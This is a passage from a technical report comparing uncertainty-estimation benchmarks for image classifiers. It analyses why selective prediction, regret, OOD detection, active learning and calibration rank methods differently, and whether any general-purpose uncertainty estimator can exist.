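| Deep ensemble | 0.959 | 0.478 | 8 | 0.136 | 3 |

The evidential network is first on one version of the metric and last on the other. Its probabilities must be far from the annotators', since its average regret over all images is above 0.81, compared with 0.34 for MC dropout at the lower dropout rate. But its score ranks the images by regret very well. Low accuracy alone can't explain its raw area, because SWAG is slightly less accurate and has the best raw area.

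Across the fourteen methods, the rankings by normalized and raw regret have a correlation of just 0.54, even though the task, loss, networks and uncertainty scores are the same. Neither version is wrong, because someone who has to keep an existing classifier needs a good ordering of its outputs, while someone choosing a whole system also cares how much regret there is to begin with.

Normalizing doesn't remove the influence of the classifier either. In the active learning experiment, Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on growing numbers of randomly chosen images and always used the same version of MC dropout to score uncertainty. Between 2,000 and 9,000 labels, accuracy rose from 59% to 87%, and the normalized regret area fell from 0.753 to 0.429, even though this metric is meant to judge the score alone. The choice of normalization also matters. On ImageNet, PostNet and SNGP each rank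 quite differently on rAULC than on E-AURC.

How much of the between-task disagreement comes from accuracy? On CIFAR-10H, more accurate methods tend to be better at OOD detection (a correlation of 0.28 for near-OOD and 0.47 for far-OOD) but worse at normalized selective prediction under 0/1 loss (−0.55). These opposite trends pull the two rankings apart. A partial correlation estimates what would be left if all methods were equally accurate. With $r_{xy}$ as the correlation between two tasks, and $r_{xa}$ and $r_{ya}$ as their correlations with accuracy, it is

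$$r_{xy\cdot a} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xa}\,r_{ya}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xa}^2)(1-r_{ya}^2)}}$$

Applying this formula to the published Spearman correlations gives the following results.

| Compared with | Near-OOD, published | Near-OOD, equal accuracy | Far-OOD, published | Far-OOD, equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, log score | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Regret, 0/1 loss | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
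| Selective prediction, log score | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Selective prediction, 0/1 loss | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

All eight correlations rise. Under 0/1 loss, OOD detection and selective prediction go from weak to fairly good agreement, so accuracy may largely explain why they seemed to favour different methods. Under the log score, the correlations with regret remain low. These estimates are rough because they are based on fourteen methods. They also treat accuracy as separate from the method, although some methods lose accuracy because of how they work.

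Active learning has a similar problem, which is easiest to see on APPA-REAL, the dataset of age guesses. The active learning metric there is the average error of the retrained networks in years. PostNet ranks first on regret but last of fourteen on this metric, with an error of 8.24 years. Its network predicts ages poorly from few labels whichever images it gets, with an error of 10.89 years when the images are random. Choosing images by PostNet's score instead reduced the error by 24%, the second-largest improvement. NatPN had the largest improvement, at 29%, but ranks second to last on the metric.

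Ranking the methods by improvement over random choice instead of by final error raises the correlation between active learning and regret on APPA-REAL from −0.08 to 0.30. This ranking is also biased, since a bad network has more room to improve. Still, the negative correlation came mostly from differences in how well the networks predict.

Even a small change in a metric's formula can affect how strongly it correlates with performance on other tasks. The usual regret-coverage curve divides the total regret of the kept images by the number kept. A "generalized" version divides by the number of all test images, which gives less weight to mistakes among the few most certain images. If ten of 100 images are kept and their total regret is 2, the first version gives 0.2 and the second 0.02. The two versions nearly always rank methods alike. The main exception is regret under the Brier score on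 CIFAR-10H, where the generalized version raises the correlation with far-OOD detection from 0.22 to 0.53, and with active learning from 0.24 to 0.56.

### Which score represents the method

Most methods can output several uncertainty scores, and anyone running a benchmark has to pick one. Paplhám and colleagues mainly use the epistemic score, which is reasonable in a paper about epistemic uncertainty. But under 0/1 loss, much of the ranking depends on this choice.

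On regret under 0/1 loss, the deep ensemble ranks sixth when its epistemic score is used, with a normalized area of 0.347, and first when its total uncertainty is used, with an area of 0.066. The two rankings of all fourteen methods have a correlation of only 0.29, although the task and the networks are the same.

The likely reason is ties. For an ensemble with members $p_1, \dots, p_M$ whose average prediction favours class $\hat y$, the epistemic score under 0/1 loss is

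$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl(\max_c p_m(c) - p_m(\hat y)\Bigr)$$

The epistemic score is 0 whenever every ensemble member favours the same class. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 95% and another gives it 60%, the score is 0, the same as if both had given it 100%. Many images therefore tie at zero, and Paplhám and colleagues put tied images in random order. The total uncertainty in this example is one minus the average probability of "cat", or 0.225, which still separates this image from an easy one.

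The results fit this explanation well, since the ranking largely separates methods with many tied scores from methods with few. The Laplace approximation and SubEnsemble have areas of 0.969 and 0.950 with their epistemic scores, close to the 1 expected from a random ordering, but 0.103 and 0.100 with total uncertainty. The top three methods by epistemic score are DDU, the evidential network and PostNet, whose epistemic scores don't depend on a vote between sampled predictions.

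The next table shows how the correlation between OOD detection and regret changes if the regret task uses total uncertainty. OOD detection uses the epistemic score throughout.

| Pair of tasks | Regret by epistemic score | Regret by total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD detection and regret, 0/1 loss | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Far-OOD detection and regret, 0/1 loss | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Near-OOD detection and regret, log score | 0.18 | 0.08 |
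| Far-OOD detection and regret, log score | 0.04 | −0.09 |

Choosing a better uncertainty score removes most of the disagreement with far-OOD detection under 0/1 loss, but makes no useful difference under the log score. With that loss, the epistemic and total scores already rank the methods almost identically (correlation 0.92), and the biggest change is that NatPN is no longer last.

Treating the higher correlations as the correct ones would be a mistake. A user who wants one number for both tasks can't switch between epistemic and total uncertainty, but a user who wants one method can, because a deep ensemble provides both without extra computation. A benchmark that allows only one score per method will tend to understate how widely useful such a method is.

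### Tuning for one task

Mucsányi and colleagues tuned each method for correctness AUROC, with ten search trials per method. Their benchmark may therefore understate how well a method could do on other tasks if it were tuned for them.

Tuning can matter a lot for the Mahalanobis method, because part of it is also trained directly for one task. The method measures distances in several layers of the network, and a small classifier trained on a mix of ordinary and corrupted photos learns how to weight the layers. On ImageNet, the corrupted photos had severity two on a scale of one to five.

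| Severity of the test corruptions | How Mahalanobis compares on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 2 | best of all methods |
| 3 | behind shallow and deep ensembles |
| 4 and 5 | behind the softmax baseline |

Every method detects stronger corruptions more easily, but Mahalanobis improves less than the others. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that it may not generalize well beyond the severity it was trained on. On CIFAR-10 its lead also shrinks as the corruptions get stronger, though there its score may have reached the maximum before the others did.

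Mahalanobis alone has a large effect on the correlation between tasks. In the eleven-method rank table from the first version of the paper, the correlation between correctness prediction and OOD detection is 0.29. If Mahalanobis moved from first place on OOD detection to just below the baseline, and the other ten methods kept their order, the correlation would be 0.73. The other methods would probably move a little too, so 0.73 isn't a prediction for severity four. But the change shows that much of the disagreement in that table depends on testing one detector on exactly the corruptions it was trained on.

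Whether this is a flaw depends on what the user knows in advance. If a factory knows that its camera lens gets dirty in a particular way, training a detector on dirty-lens photos is sensible, and Mahalanobis's first place is fair. If nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, the result at severity two overstates how well Mahalanobis would do.

Paplhám and colleagues tuned fewer settings. On CIFAR-10 they mostly used ready-made networks that share one training recipe. On DCIC, deep ensembles, evidential networks and DDU used a different optimizer from the other methods. Jaeger and colleagues recommend keeping the architecture and training procedure the same across methods, with some exceptions, to avoid this kind of difference.

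This matters particularly for DDU, because its excellent OOD detection and very poor regret area cause much of the disagreement on DCIC. On CIFAR-10H, with the shared recipe, DDU is second at near-OOD detection and a respectable fifth on regret. The optimizer probably isn't the whole explanation, because deep ensembles were trained with it too and did well on regret. The smaller datasets and the pretrained networks could also be responsible. Neither benchmark tuned every method separately for every task, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement would remain if they had.

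### The same task on different data

Mucsányi and colleagues also compared the rankings of methods under each metric on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The rankings mostly differed between the two datasets, whereas they would be similar if each task had its own best methods.

| Metric | Rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ECE | 0.61 |
| rAULC | 0.58 |
| Area under the accuracy-coverage curve | 0.53 |
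| Correctness AUROC | 0.52 |
| Human disagreement, log score | 0.49 |
| E-AURC | 0.42 |
| OOD AUROC | 0.37 |
| Correctness, log score | 0.36 |
| Human disagreement, Brier score | 0.35 |
| Human disagreement, AUROC | 0.29 |
| Accuracy | 0.22 |
| Correctness, Brier score | 0.16 |
| Human disagreement, rank correlation | 0.08 |

Nine of the thirteen correlations are below 0.5, and the best method differs on nine of the thirteen metrics. In the first version of the paper, several metrics for correctness and calibration correlated above 0.7 with each other on ImageNet. Someone who wants to know which methods will catch errors on ImageNet may therefore learn more from the methods' calibration on ImageNet than from how well they catch errors on CIFAR-10.

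A low correlation between two tasks on one dataset can't show by itself that the tasks favour different methods in general, because changing the dataset might reorder the methods just as much even if the task stayed the same. The result is still useful to someone whose data resemble that dataset.

The two experiments differ not only in their images but also in their networks, starting weights and procedures for collecting human labels. Many methods are also nearly tied on CIFAR-10. Even plain accuracy, which doesn't involve uncertainty scores, has a correlation of only 0.22.

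The DCIC results allow a cleaner comparison because Paplhám and colleagues used the same network architecture and the same fifteen methods on every dataset. The table below uses their published ranks for Benthic, MiceBone, Pig and Treeversity#1, where the regret rankings are reasonably stable. The networks were trained on annotator distributions, and regret is measured with the log score.

| Comparison | Average Spearman correlation | Range |
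|---|---|---|
| Regret on two different datasets | 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.71 |
| OOD detection on two different datasets | 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| OOD detection and regret on the same dataset | 0.13 | −0.05 to 0.27 |
| OOD detection on one dataset and regret on another | 0.07 | −0.32 to 0.50 |

Changing the task reduces agreement much more than changing the dataset does. A method's regret rank on the pig photos predicts its regret rank on the bone images better than its OOD rank on the bone images does. This is the strongest evidence in either benchmark that the task matters, because differences between datasets can't produce it.

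The comparison covers only four datasets. Every row also includes the same fifteen methods, so DDU and MFVI, which have opposite strengths, lower the between-task correlations every time. The unfamiliar inputs for each dataset come from the other DCIC datasets, so the OOD results share test images. This could raise the agreement in the second row, but not in the first.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

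No published benchmark controls for all of these problems at once. One that did could work as follows:

1. Include at least thirty methods, sort them into families before the experiment, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole families instead of single methods.
2. Apply as many methods as possible to the same trained networks. For those that need their own training, fix the architecture and the training recipe, and report accuracy along with both raw and normalized areas.
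3. Decide in advance which uncertainty score each method uses on each task. Then repeat the analysis with total uncertainty on every task, and again with the score that works best on held-out data.
4. Give every method the same number of tuning trials. Tune once for a neutral target, such as the log score on held-out data, and once for each task separately. Keep the types of unfamiliar input used in the final test out of the tuning.
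5. Use at least five seeds and four datasets with several human labels per image, and change the test images with the seed.

Active learning takes most of the compute. Paplhám and colleagues trained 1,050 networks for all their other tasks, but retrained almost 22,000 for active learning. A first version could leave that task out and use the saved compute for more methods and more tuning.

The main result would be a larger version of the four-row table above, calculated for each choice of score, metric and tuning target. If the methods are given equal accuracy, suitable scores and their own tuning, and two tasks then correlate as strongly as different datasets for the same task, the benchmark's design caused the disagreement. A single method could then probably serve both tasks. If the correlation between tasks stays far lower under every setting, the tasks themselves favour different methods.

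## Why would different tasks favour different methods?

The best possible uncertainty score for one task can be a poor one for another. Even someone who knew the true label probabilities of every image would need different scores to abstain on risky predictions, spot unfamiliar inputs and choose images to label. Paplhám and colleagues derived the best possible score for four of the tasks below. The best scores for the other three follow from the definitions of their metrics.

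| Task | Best possible score for an input |
|---|---|
| Selective prediction | its expected loss |
| Regret task | its regret |
| OOD detection | how much more common it is among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones |
| Active learning, one label at a time | how much its label would reduce the retrained network's average loss |
| Predicting human disagreement | the entropy of its annotator distribution |
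| Correctness prediction | the probability that its prediction is wrong |
| Calibration | any score whose stated probabilities match the observed accuracy |

This explains how the ranking of methods can differ between tasks, but not how much it will differ. Real methods are far from perfect, and their ranking can be the same on two tasks that have different best scores.

### Abstaining

In selective prediction, the user keeps the least uncertain inputs first. Suppose there are $n$ inputs, and $c_j$ is the expected loss on the $j$-th input that the user keeps. The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the loss on the first input, the first two, and so on up to all $n$. Collecting the terms for each input gives

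$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,c_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

The first input counts in every average and the last in only one, so the weights fall from first to last. With three inputs they are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. If an input with a high loss comes before one with a low loss, swapping them moves the high loss to a smaller weight and reduces the area. So the area is smallest when the user keeps inputs in order of increasing expected loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove the result this way in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. The same proof works for the regret task if $c_j$ is the regret instead of the loss.

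The user doesn't know the true probabilities, so has to estimate the expected loss. One way is to treat each ensemble member's predicted probabilities as possibly the true ones, calculate the expected loss of the average prediction under each, and take the mean. The result is the total uncertainty, and its formula depends on the loss. The table shows the total uncertainty for two photos from the start of the report. A network gives the first photo probabilities of 70% cat, 15% dog and 15% fox, and the second 60% cat, 40% dog and 0% fox.

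| Loss | Total uncertainty | First photo | Second photo | Drop first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | entropy, in bits | 1.18 | 0.97 | first photo |
| Brier score | $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$ | 0.465 | 0.480 | second photo |
| 0/1 loss | $1 - \max_c p_c$ | 0.30 | 0.40 | second photo |

So the best score can change even within one task, if the user changes the loss.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier tested whether matching the uncertainty measure to the loss helps. They trained random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, to predict a piece of land's forest type from map data. The table shows the mean loss on the kept inputs (lower is better), averaged over all coverages, when the inputs with the lowest total uncertainty are kept.

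| Loss that matters to the user | Log measure | Brier measure | 0/1 measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Brier score | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| 0/1 loss | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |

Matching clearly helped with 0/1 loss. With the other two losses, the matched measure was about as good as the best one but not better. Results were similar on a second dataset, of poker hands, where the matched measure was within 0.004 of its closest alternative for all three losses. These results don't contradict the proof, which assumes that the score equals the expected loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier warn that poor estimates weaken the gains.

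Choosing the wrong component of uncertainty usually did more harm than choosing the wrong loss. On the forest data with the log score, the area rose from 0.916 to 1.047 when epistemic uncertainty replaced total uncertainty. The paper therefore questions the common practice of judging epistemic scores by selective prediction, for which total uncertainty is the right score.

### Limits on both loss and regret

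Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the conflict between selective prediction and the regret task with the blurred photo and the rare breed from the earlier regret example. Under the log score, the blurred photo has an expected loss of 0.69, all of it aleatoric, and the rare breed has an expected loss of 0.60, all of it regret. Selective prediction rejects the blurred photo first because its total expected loss is higher, while the regret task rejects the rare breed first because its regret is higher.

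Which photo counts as more uncertain depends on what the answer is for. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue more generally that researchers should define uncertainty by the decision it informs. A user who is harmed by every mistake should worry more about the blurred photo, while a user who can send one photo to a better classifier should send the one of the rare breed.

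Some users care about both. A hospital might want to automate as many scans as possible while keeping the average loss below one limit and the average regret below another. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for this joint task is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric part $A$ and the regret $E$:

$$s(x) = (1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \lambda \le 1$$

The main idea of the proof is to give each limit a price. Keeping an input increases coverage but uses up part of both allowances. If a unit of loss costs $a$ and a unit of regret costs $b$, then keeping the input costs

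$$a(A+E) + bE = aA + (a+b)E$$

The user should keep every input whose weighted sum is below some threshold. Dividing this sum by $2a+b$ gives a score whose two weights add up to 1, with a weight of $\lambda = (a+b)/(2a+b)$ on regret. If only the limit on loss matters, $b$ is 0, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and the score orders inputs by expected loss. If only the limit on regret matters, $a$ is 0, $\lambda$ is 1 and the score is the regret. The weight on regret never falls below 1/2, because regret is also part of the loss.

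At $\lambda = 0.5$, the blurred photo scores 0.35 and the rare breed scores 0.30. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the scores are 0.28 and 0.36. The order reverses at about $\lambda = 0.54$, so even a fairly mild limit on regret can change which photo the user should reject.

The theorem assumes that exact ties are rare. Under 0/1 loss they are common, and the best rule may have to keep a random share of the tied inputs.

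One method could serve this family of tasks if it estimated both $A$ and $E$ accurately, because the user would only have to change $\lambda$. The theorem doesn't cover OOD detection or active learning, whose best scores aren't weighted sums of $A$ and $E$.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector can make two kinds of mistake: it can flag a familiar input or miss an unfamiliar one. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, identifies the score that catches the most unfamiliar inputs for any given rate of false alarms. It is the density ratio

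$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

An invented example shows why. Suppose that a classifier of animals receives three kinds of photo.

| Kind of photo | Share of familiar inputs | Share of unfamiliar inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 1% | 70% | 70 |
| Blurred animal | 19% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Sharp animal | 80% | 5% | 0.06 |

Flagging the trucks catches 70% of the unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on only 1% of the familiar ones. Flagging the blurred animals catches 25% and raises false alarms on 19%, so they should rank second, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. If the score instead measures uncertainty about the label, and the network confidently mistakes every truck for a dog, the blurred animals rank first and the trucks last, and the AUROC is 0.25.

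The density ratio depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive, so strictly speaking every OOD test set has its own best score. The ratio doesn't involve the classifier's loss or the true labels.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure other properties. Methods based on a classifier's output measure uncertainty about the label, and methods based on its internal features measure distance from the training data. Either kind can therefore be wrong about whether an input is unfamiliar.

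Uncertainty about an image's label is an unreliable sign that the image is unfamiliar. Some familiar images are ambiguous, such as ImageNet photos that show objects from several classes. Networks' predictions for these photos were unusually uncertain, and scores based on the networks' outputs separated the photos from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also make confident predictions for unfamiliar images. Across fourteen ImageNet networks, output-based scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

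Methods that rely on a network's features fail when training hasn't required the network to learn what distinguishes new inputs from the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

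Even a perfect measure of how rare an input is in the training data isn't necessarily the best way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with familiar ones drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare in the training data, so a score based on rarity is the same for both. But 2 is about seven times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times rarer among unfamiliar inputs. The rarity score has an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density.

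Li and colleagues, who use these two distributions as an illustration, found a similar effect with real images. They fitted Gaussians to the features of ImageNet photos, then gradually replaced the fitted shapes with a cruder one. As they did so, the model got steadily worse at describing the familiar photos but better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

The best features also depend on what the detector has to find. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select features for the Mahalanobis method, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features selected for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on other collections. This may help explain why, in the 2024 benchmark, the Mahalanobis method was best only on corruptions of the severity it was trained on.

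Corrupted photos create a more direct conflict between tasks. A robust classifier should give the same prediction for a photo and a slightly noisy copy, but then its output can't be used to detect the noise. Outlier exposure favours detection instead, by training a network to be uncertain about a chosen set of unfamiliar images. In Li and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, it improved detection of most unfamiliar classes but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered images from familiar classes.

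Epistemic uncertainty isn't a full solution either, because it shrinks as the training set grows, while a truck still belongs to none of an animal classifier's classes, however many animals it trains on. Li and colleagues applied a last-layer Laplace approximation to a three-class classifier. As they added training data, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

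They conclude that using such classifiers for OOD detection is fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong as practical advice, since the deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.90 even for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Label uncertainty often rises on unfamiliar images, so it can be a useful proxy for unfamiliarity. But the quality of this proxy depends on the images, so the agreement between OOD detection and other tasks should depend on them too.

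### Which epistemic measure detects unfamiliar inputs best?

The density ratio doesn't involve a loss, so the theory doesn't determine which loss an epistemic score for OOD detection should use. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier compared three versions of the score experimentally and got these AUROCs for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

| Method | Log measure | Brier measure | 0/1 measure |
|---|---|---|---|
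| Deep ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| MC dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |

The log measure (mutual information) also did best in all 20 of the other comparisons, which used different unfamiliar images or had ImageNet or food photos as the familiar ones. The 0/1 measure does badly here because many inputs tie at zero, which also hurt it on the regret task.

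The choice of measure also changes which method looks best. The deep ensemble scores best on the log measure and Laplace on the 0/1 measure. A benchmark that used one measure for every task could therefore rank a different method first than one that matched the measure to the task.

These experiments compare epistemic measures only with each other, so they don't show that mutual information beats total uncertainty at OOD detection. Mucsányi and colleagues compared more aggregators and found that mutual information was a poor choice for some methods. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier caution that the advantage of mutual information may depend on the type of unfamiliar input.

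### Choosing what to label

Active learning is about the next network, not the current one. Let $R(D)$ be the average loss over all inputs of a network trained on the labelled set $D$. If the user can buy one label, the best input $x$ is the one with the largest expected error reduction,

$$s(x) = R(D) - \mathbb{E}_y\bigl[R(D \cup \{(x,y)\})\bigr]$$

where the average is over the labels $y$ that the input might turn out to have.

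This score can differ greatly from regret, which describes a single input. Suppose a rare breed makes up 0.1% of all photos, the network's regret on each is 0.60, and one label would remove that regret. The average loss would fall by 0.0006. Tabby cats make up 20% of all photos, with a regret of only 0.05 each, and one label would halve it. The average loss would then fall by 0.005, about eight times as much. The user should label a tabby, even though the network's regret is far higher on the rare breed.

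Nobody can calculate this score exactly for a deep network. In the CIFAR-10 experiment there are 49,000 unlabelled images and ten possible labels, so choosing just the first image would mean retraining the network 490,000 times. Choosing 1,000 images at once is even harder, because the images with the highest individual scores might be near-copies of each other.

If the aim is instead to learn as much as possible about the network's weights, the best score for choosing a single example to label is mutual information. For an ideal Bayesian learner, this equals the expected regret under the log score. The conflict between active learning and regret therefore depends partly on the goal of labelling. Benchmarks measure the accuracy of the retrained networks, which fits expected error reduction better than mutual information.

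Paplhám and colleagues also checked what a high score on their active learning metric reflects. They compared 31 ways of choosing images to label for the same type of network on CIFAR-10. The ways that led to higher accuracy also tended to produce networks with lower average regret under the log score (rank correlation 0.76). But accuracy was hardly related to how well an uncertainty score ordered the images by regret (0.17). Choosing good images to label reduces regret, but it doesn't necessarily help the uncertainty score identify which images still have high regret.

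### Conflicting results on active learning

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier recommend the epistemic measure based on 0/1 loss for active learning, arguing that a label helps most when plausible predictions disagree about the most likely class. They tested this with MC dropout and small networks on handwritten digits, clothing and medical images, adding labels over 50 rounds. The 0/1 measure needed the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy on the three datasets in the main comparison, and it also did well on three others.

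The results of Paplhám and colleagues on CIFAR-10 support only part of this. Nine of their methods produce different epistemic scores under the log score and 0/1 loss, and the 0/1 version led to higher accuracy for seven of them. But total uncertainty under 0/1 loss did at least as well overall, beating the epistemic version for seven of thirteen methods, doing worse for five and tying for one. Its largest gains were also bigger than its losses. For DropConnect, average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 81.1%, while the largest loss for any method was 1.1 percentage points.

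Simple scores from a single network are also competitive. Eight comparisons on the DCIC datasets included three simple scores and the epistemic and total uncertainty of three methods. A simple score was best in four comparisons, and in two of those it was the margin between the top two probabilities. Total uncertainty was best in two others, and epistemic uncertainty in the remaining two. These epistemic scores mainly used the log score, so the results are only indirect evidence about the 0/1 measure.

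Differences between the experiments may explain their conflicting results. Predictions from small networks trained on few labels often differ in the most likely class, so the 0/1 measure can separate many of the images. If the predictions mostly agree, many images tie at zero and the measure can't rank them. Neither experiment tests this explanation, but if it is correct, the best measure would depend on the network and the stage of labelling as well as the task.

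### Calibration has no conflict at the optimum

A single score can be optimal for both calibration and AUROC, even though calibration depends on the values of the confidences and AUROC only on their order. That score is the true probability, given the input, that the prediction is right. It is calibrated by definition and gets the best possible Brier score, log score and AUROC for correctness. The AUROC result follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, applied to wrong predictions instead of unfamiliar inputs. The lemma's best score is the ratio of the input density among wrong predictions to that among right ones, which orders inputs exactly as the probability of error does. The true probability of being right is also the best score for selective prediction under 0/1 loss, because the expected loss is the probability of error.

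Real methods nevertheless rank differently on these tasks, as temperature scaling and Laplace did in the 2024 benchmark. So a difference in rankings doesn't prove that two tasks need different kinds of uncertainty, because rankings can differ even when the same score is the best possible for both.

A user can avoid this conflict fairly easily by picking the method that ranks predictions best and then adjusting its confidences on held-out data.

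### Different best scores can still rank methods alike

Paplhám and colleagues built an artificial problem in which they could calculate the best score for each task exactly. The problem is to predict a curve from 50 noisy points, and different regions of the curve have strong noise, rapid changes or little training data. For each task, they selected the 20% of inputs with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of inputs in both divided by the number in at least one.

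The overlap was 0.26 between selective prediction and regret, and at most 0.01 between selective prediction and any other task. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.11. However, the problem was designed with separate regions for each kind of difficulty, so it shows how far the best scores can diverge but not how far they usually do.

On real images the best scores are often much closer. Paplhám and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between true expected loss and regret across the images of each dataset. The table compares this correlation with how closely the two tasks' rankings of methods agree, using the log score.

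| Dataset and training labels | Loss and regret, across images | Selective prediction and regret, across methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, single labels | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Treeversity#6, single labels | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MiceBone, annotator distributions | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Treeversity#6, annotator distributions | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Pig, annotator distributions | 0.50 | 0.81 |

If loss and regret put the images in nearly the same order, a score that is good for one task has to be good for the other. The results fit this. Across all the datasets and both kinds of training label, there are six cases where loss and regret have a correlation of at least 0.93 across images and the regret ranking of methods is reasonably stable. In all six, the two tasks' rankings of methods correlate at 0.90 or higher.

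The reverse doesn't hold, since knowing that two tasks have different best scores isn't enough to predict whether they will favour different methods. In the eight other cases with stable rankings, agreement across methods ranges from 0.25 to 0.98. The Pig and Treeversity#6 datasets have almost the same correlation across images when networks learn from annotator distributions, yet the methods rank similarly across tasks on one dataset and quite differently on the other.

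Near- and far-OOD detection are another example. They use different unfamiliar images, so their density ratios differ, but the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 is almost the same for both.

One reason is that methods differ in how accurate they are as well as in what they estimate. If every method's score were the true expected loss plus random error, the methods with the smallest errors would tend to do best at selective prediction and at any other task whose best score is correlated with expected loss. On CIFAR-10H, the median normalized area is about 0.5 for both selective prediction and regret, halfway between a perfect ordering and a random one, so current methods have plenty of room to differ in accuracy.

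Tasks are more likely to favour different methods when the methods estimate different things. The Mahalanobis method measures distance in feature space, while the softmax baseline measures uncertainty about the label, so it isn't surprising that they have opposite strengths. But what a method estimates doesn't fully determine how it ranks. DDU's epistemic score is a feature density, which has no direct connection to regret, yet DDU did badly on the regret task only on the DCIC datasets, not on CIFAR-10H.

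## Does low correlation rule out a general-purpose estimator?

A low between-task correlation doesn't rule out a general-purpose estimator. A method's rank on one task does not reliably predict its rank on another, but some method may still do well on both. If two rankings of fourteen methods are unrelated, there is a 55% chance that at least one method is in the top three of both, and a 79% chance that at least one is in the top four of both.

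### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"There is no general-purpose uncertainty estimator" can mean any of these:

- No method is the best on every task.
- No method is good enough on every task.
- No single uncertainty score can serve every task.

Two tasks can have a correlation of 0 and still share a best method, as an earlier example showed. A low correlation does make this unlikely, since the same one of fourteen methods wins two unrelated tasks only 7% of the time. The simplest way to check whether one method is best everywhere is to look at which method wins each task.

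Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between methods, but whether one method is good enough for every task depends on those gaps. Suppose five methods have AUROCs between 0.900 and 0.904 on two tasks, in exactly opposite orders. The correlation is −1, but using any one of the five for both tasks loses at most 0.004 AUROC on either task. If the five had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55, in the same order on both tasks, the correlation would be 1 even though none of them would be much use.

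No single score can be optimal for abstaining, OOD detection and labelling, because each task has a different best possible score. This is a theoretical limit, so it would hold even if all current methods ranked the same on every task. But a score that isn't optimal for any task might still be adequate for all of them, and one model can also produce several scores.

The benchmarks give good evidence that no method is best on every task. The correlations don't show whether one method is good enough, which is what a practitioner usually needs to know.

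### The softmax baseline as a default

One argument for a default is that the simplest score is hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues tested this in 2022 across a wide range of causes of classifier failure, using ordinary test images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape) and entirely new classes. They compared scores from research on error detection, abstaining and OOD detection, fields that had mostly tested their methods separately.

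No method beat the softmax baseline across this range. The top softmax probability, either from a single pass or averaged over MC dropout samples, was the best or nearly best score on every kind of test except new classes.

The table shows some of their results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Each value is the error rate on the kept images, averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. Keeping an image from a new class counts as an error, and the new-class tests leave out the classifier's mistakes on familiar images.

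| Test images | Top softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis does better than the softmax score on two of the new-class tests, but by no more than 3.3 percentage points. On new subtypes it does worse by 8.8 points. Someone who didn't know what kind of failure to expect would do better with the softmax score.

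The baseline may also be better than some published comparisons suggest. A very confident network can produce top probabilities so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1, which creates ties. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found such rounding errors on 82% of images at the usual 32-bit precision. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the baseline's correctness AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95.

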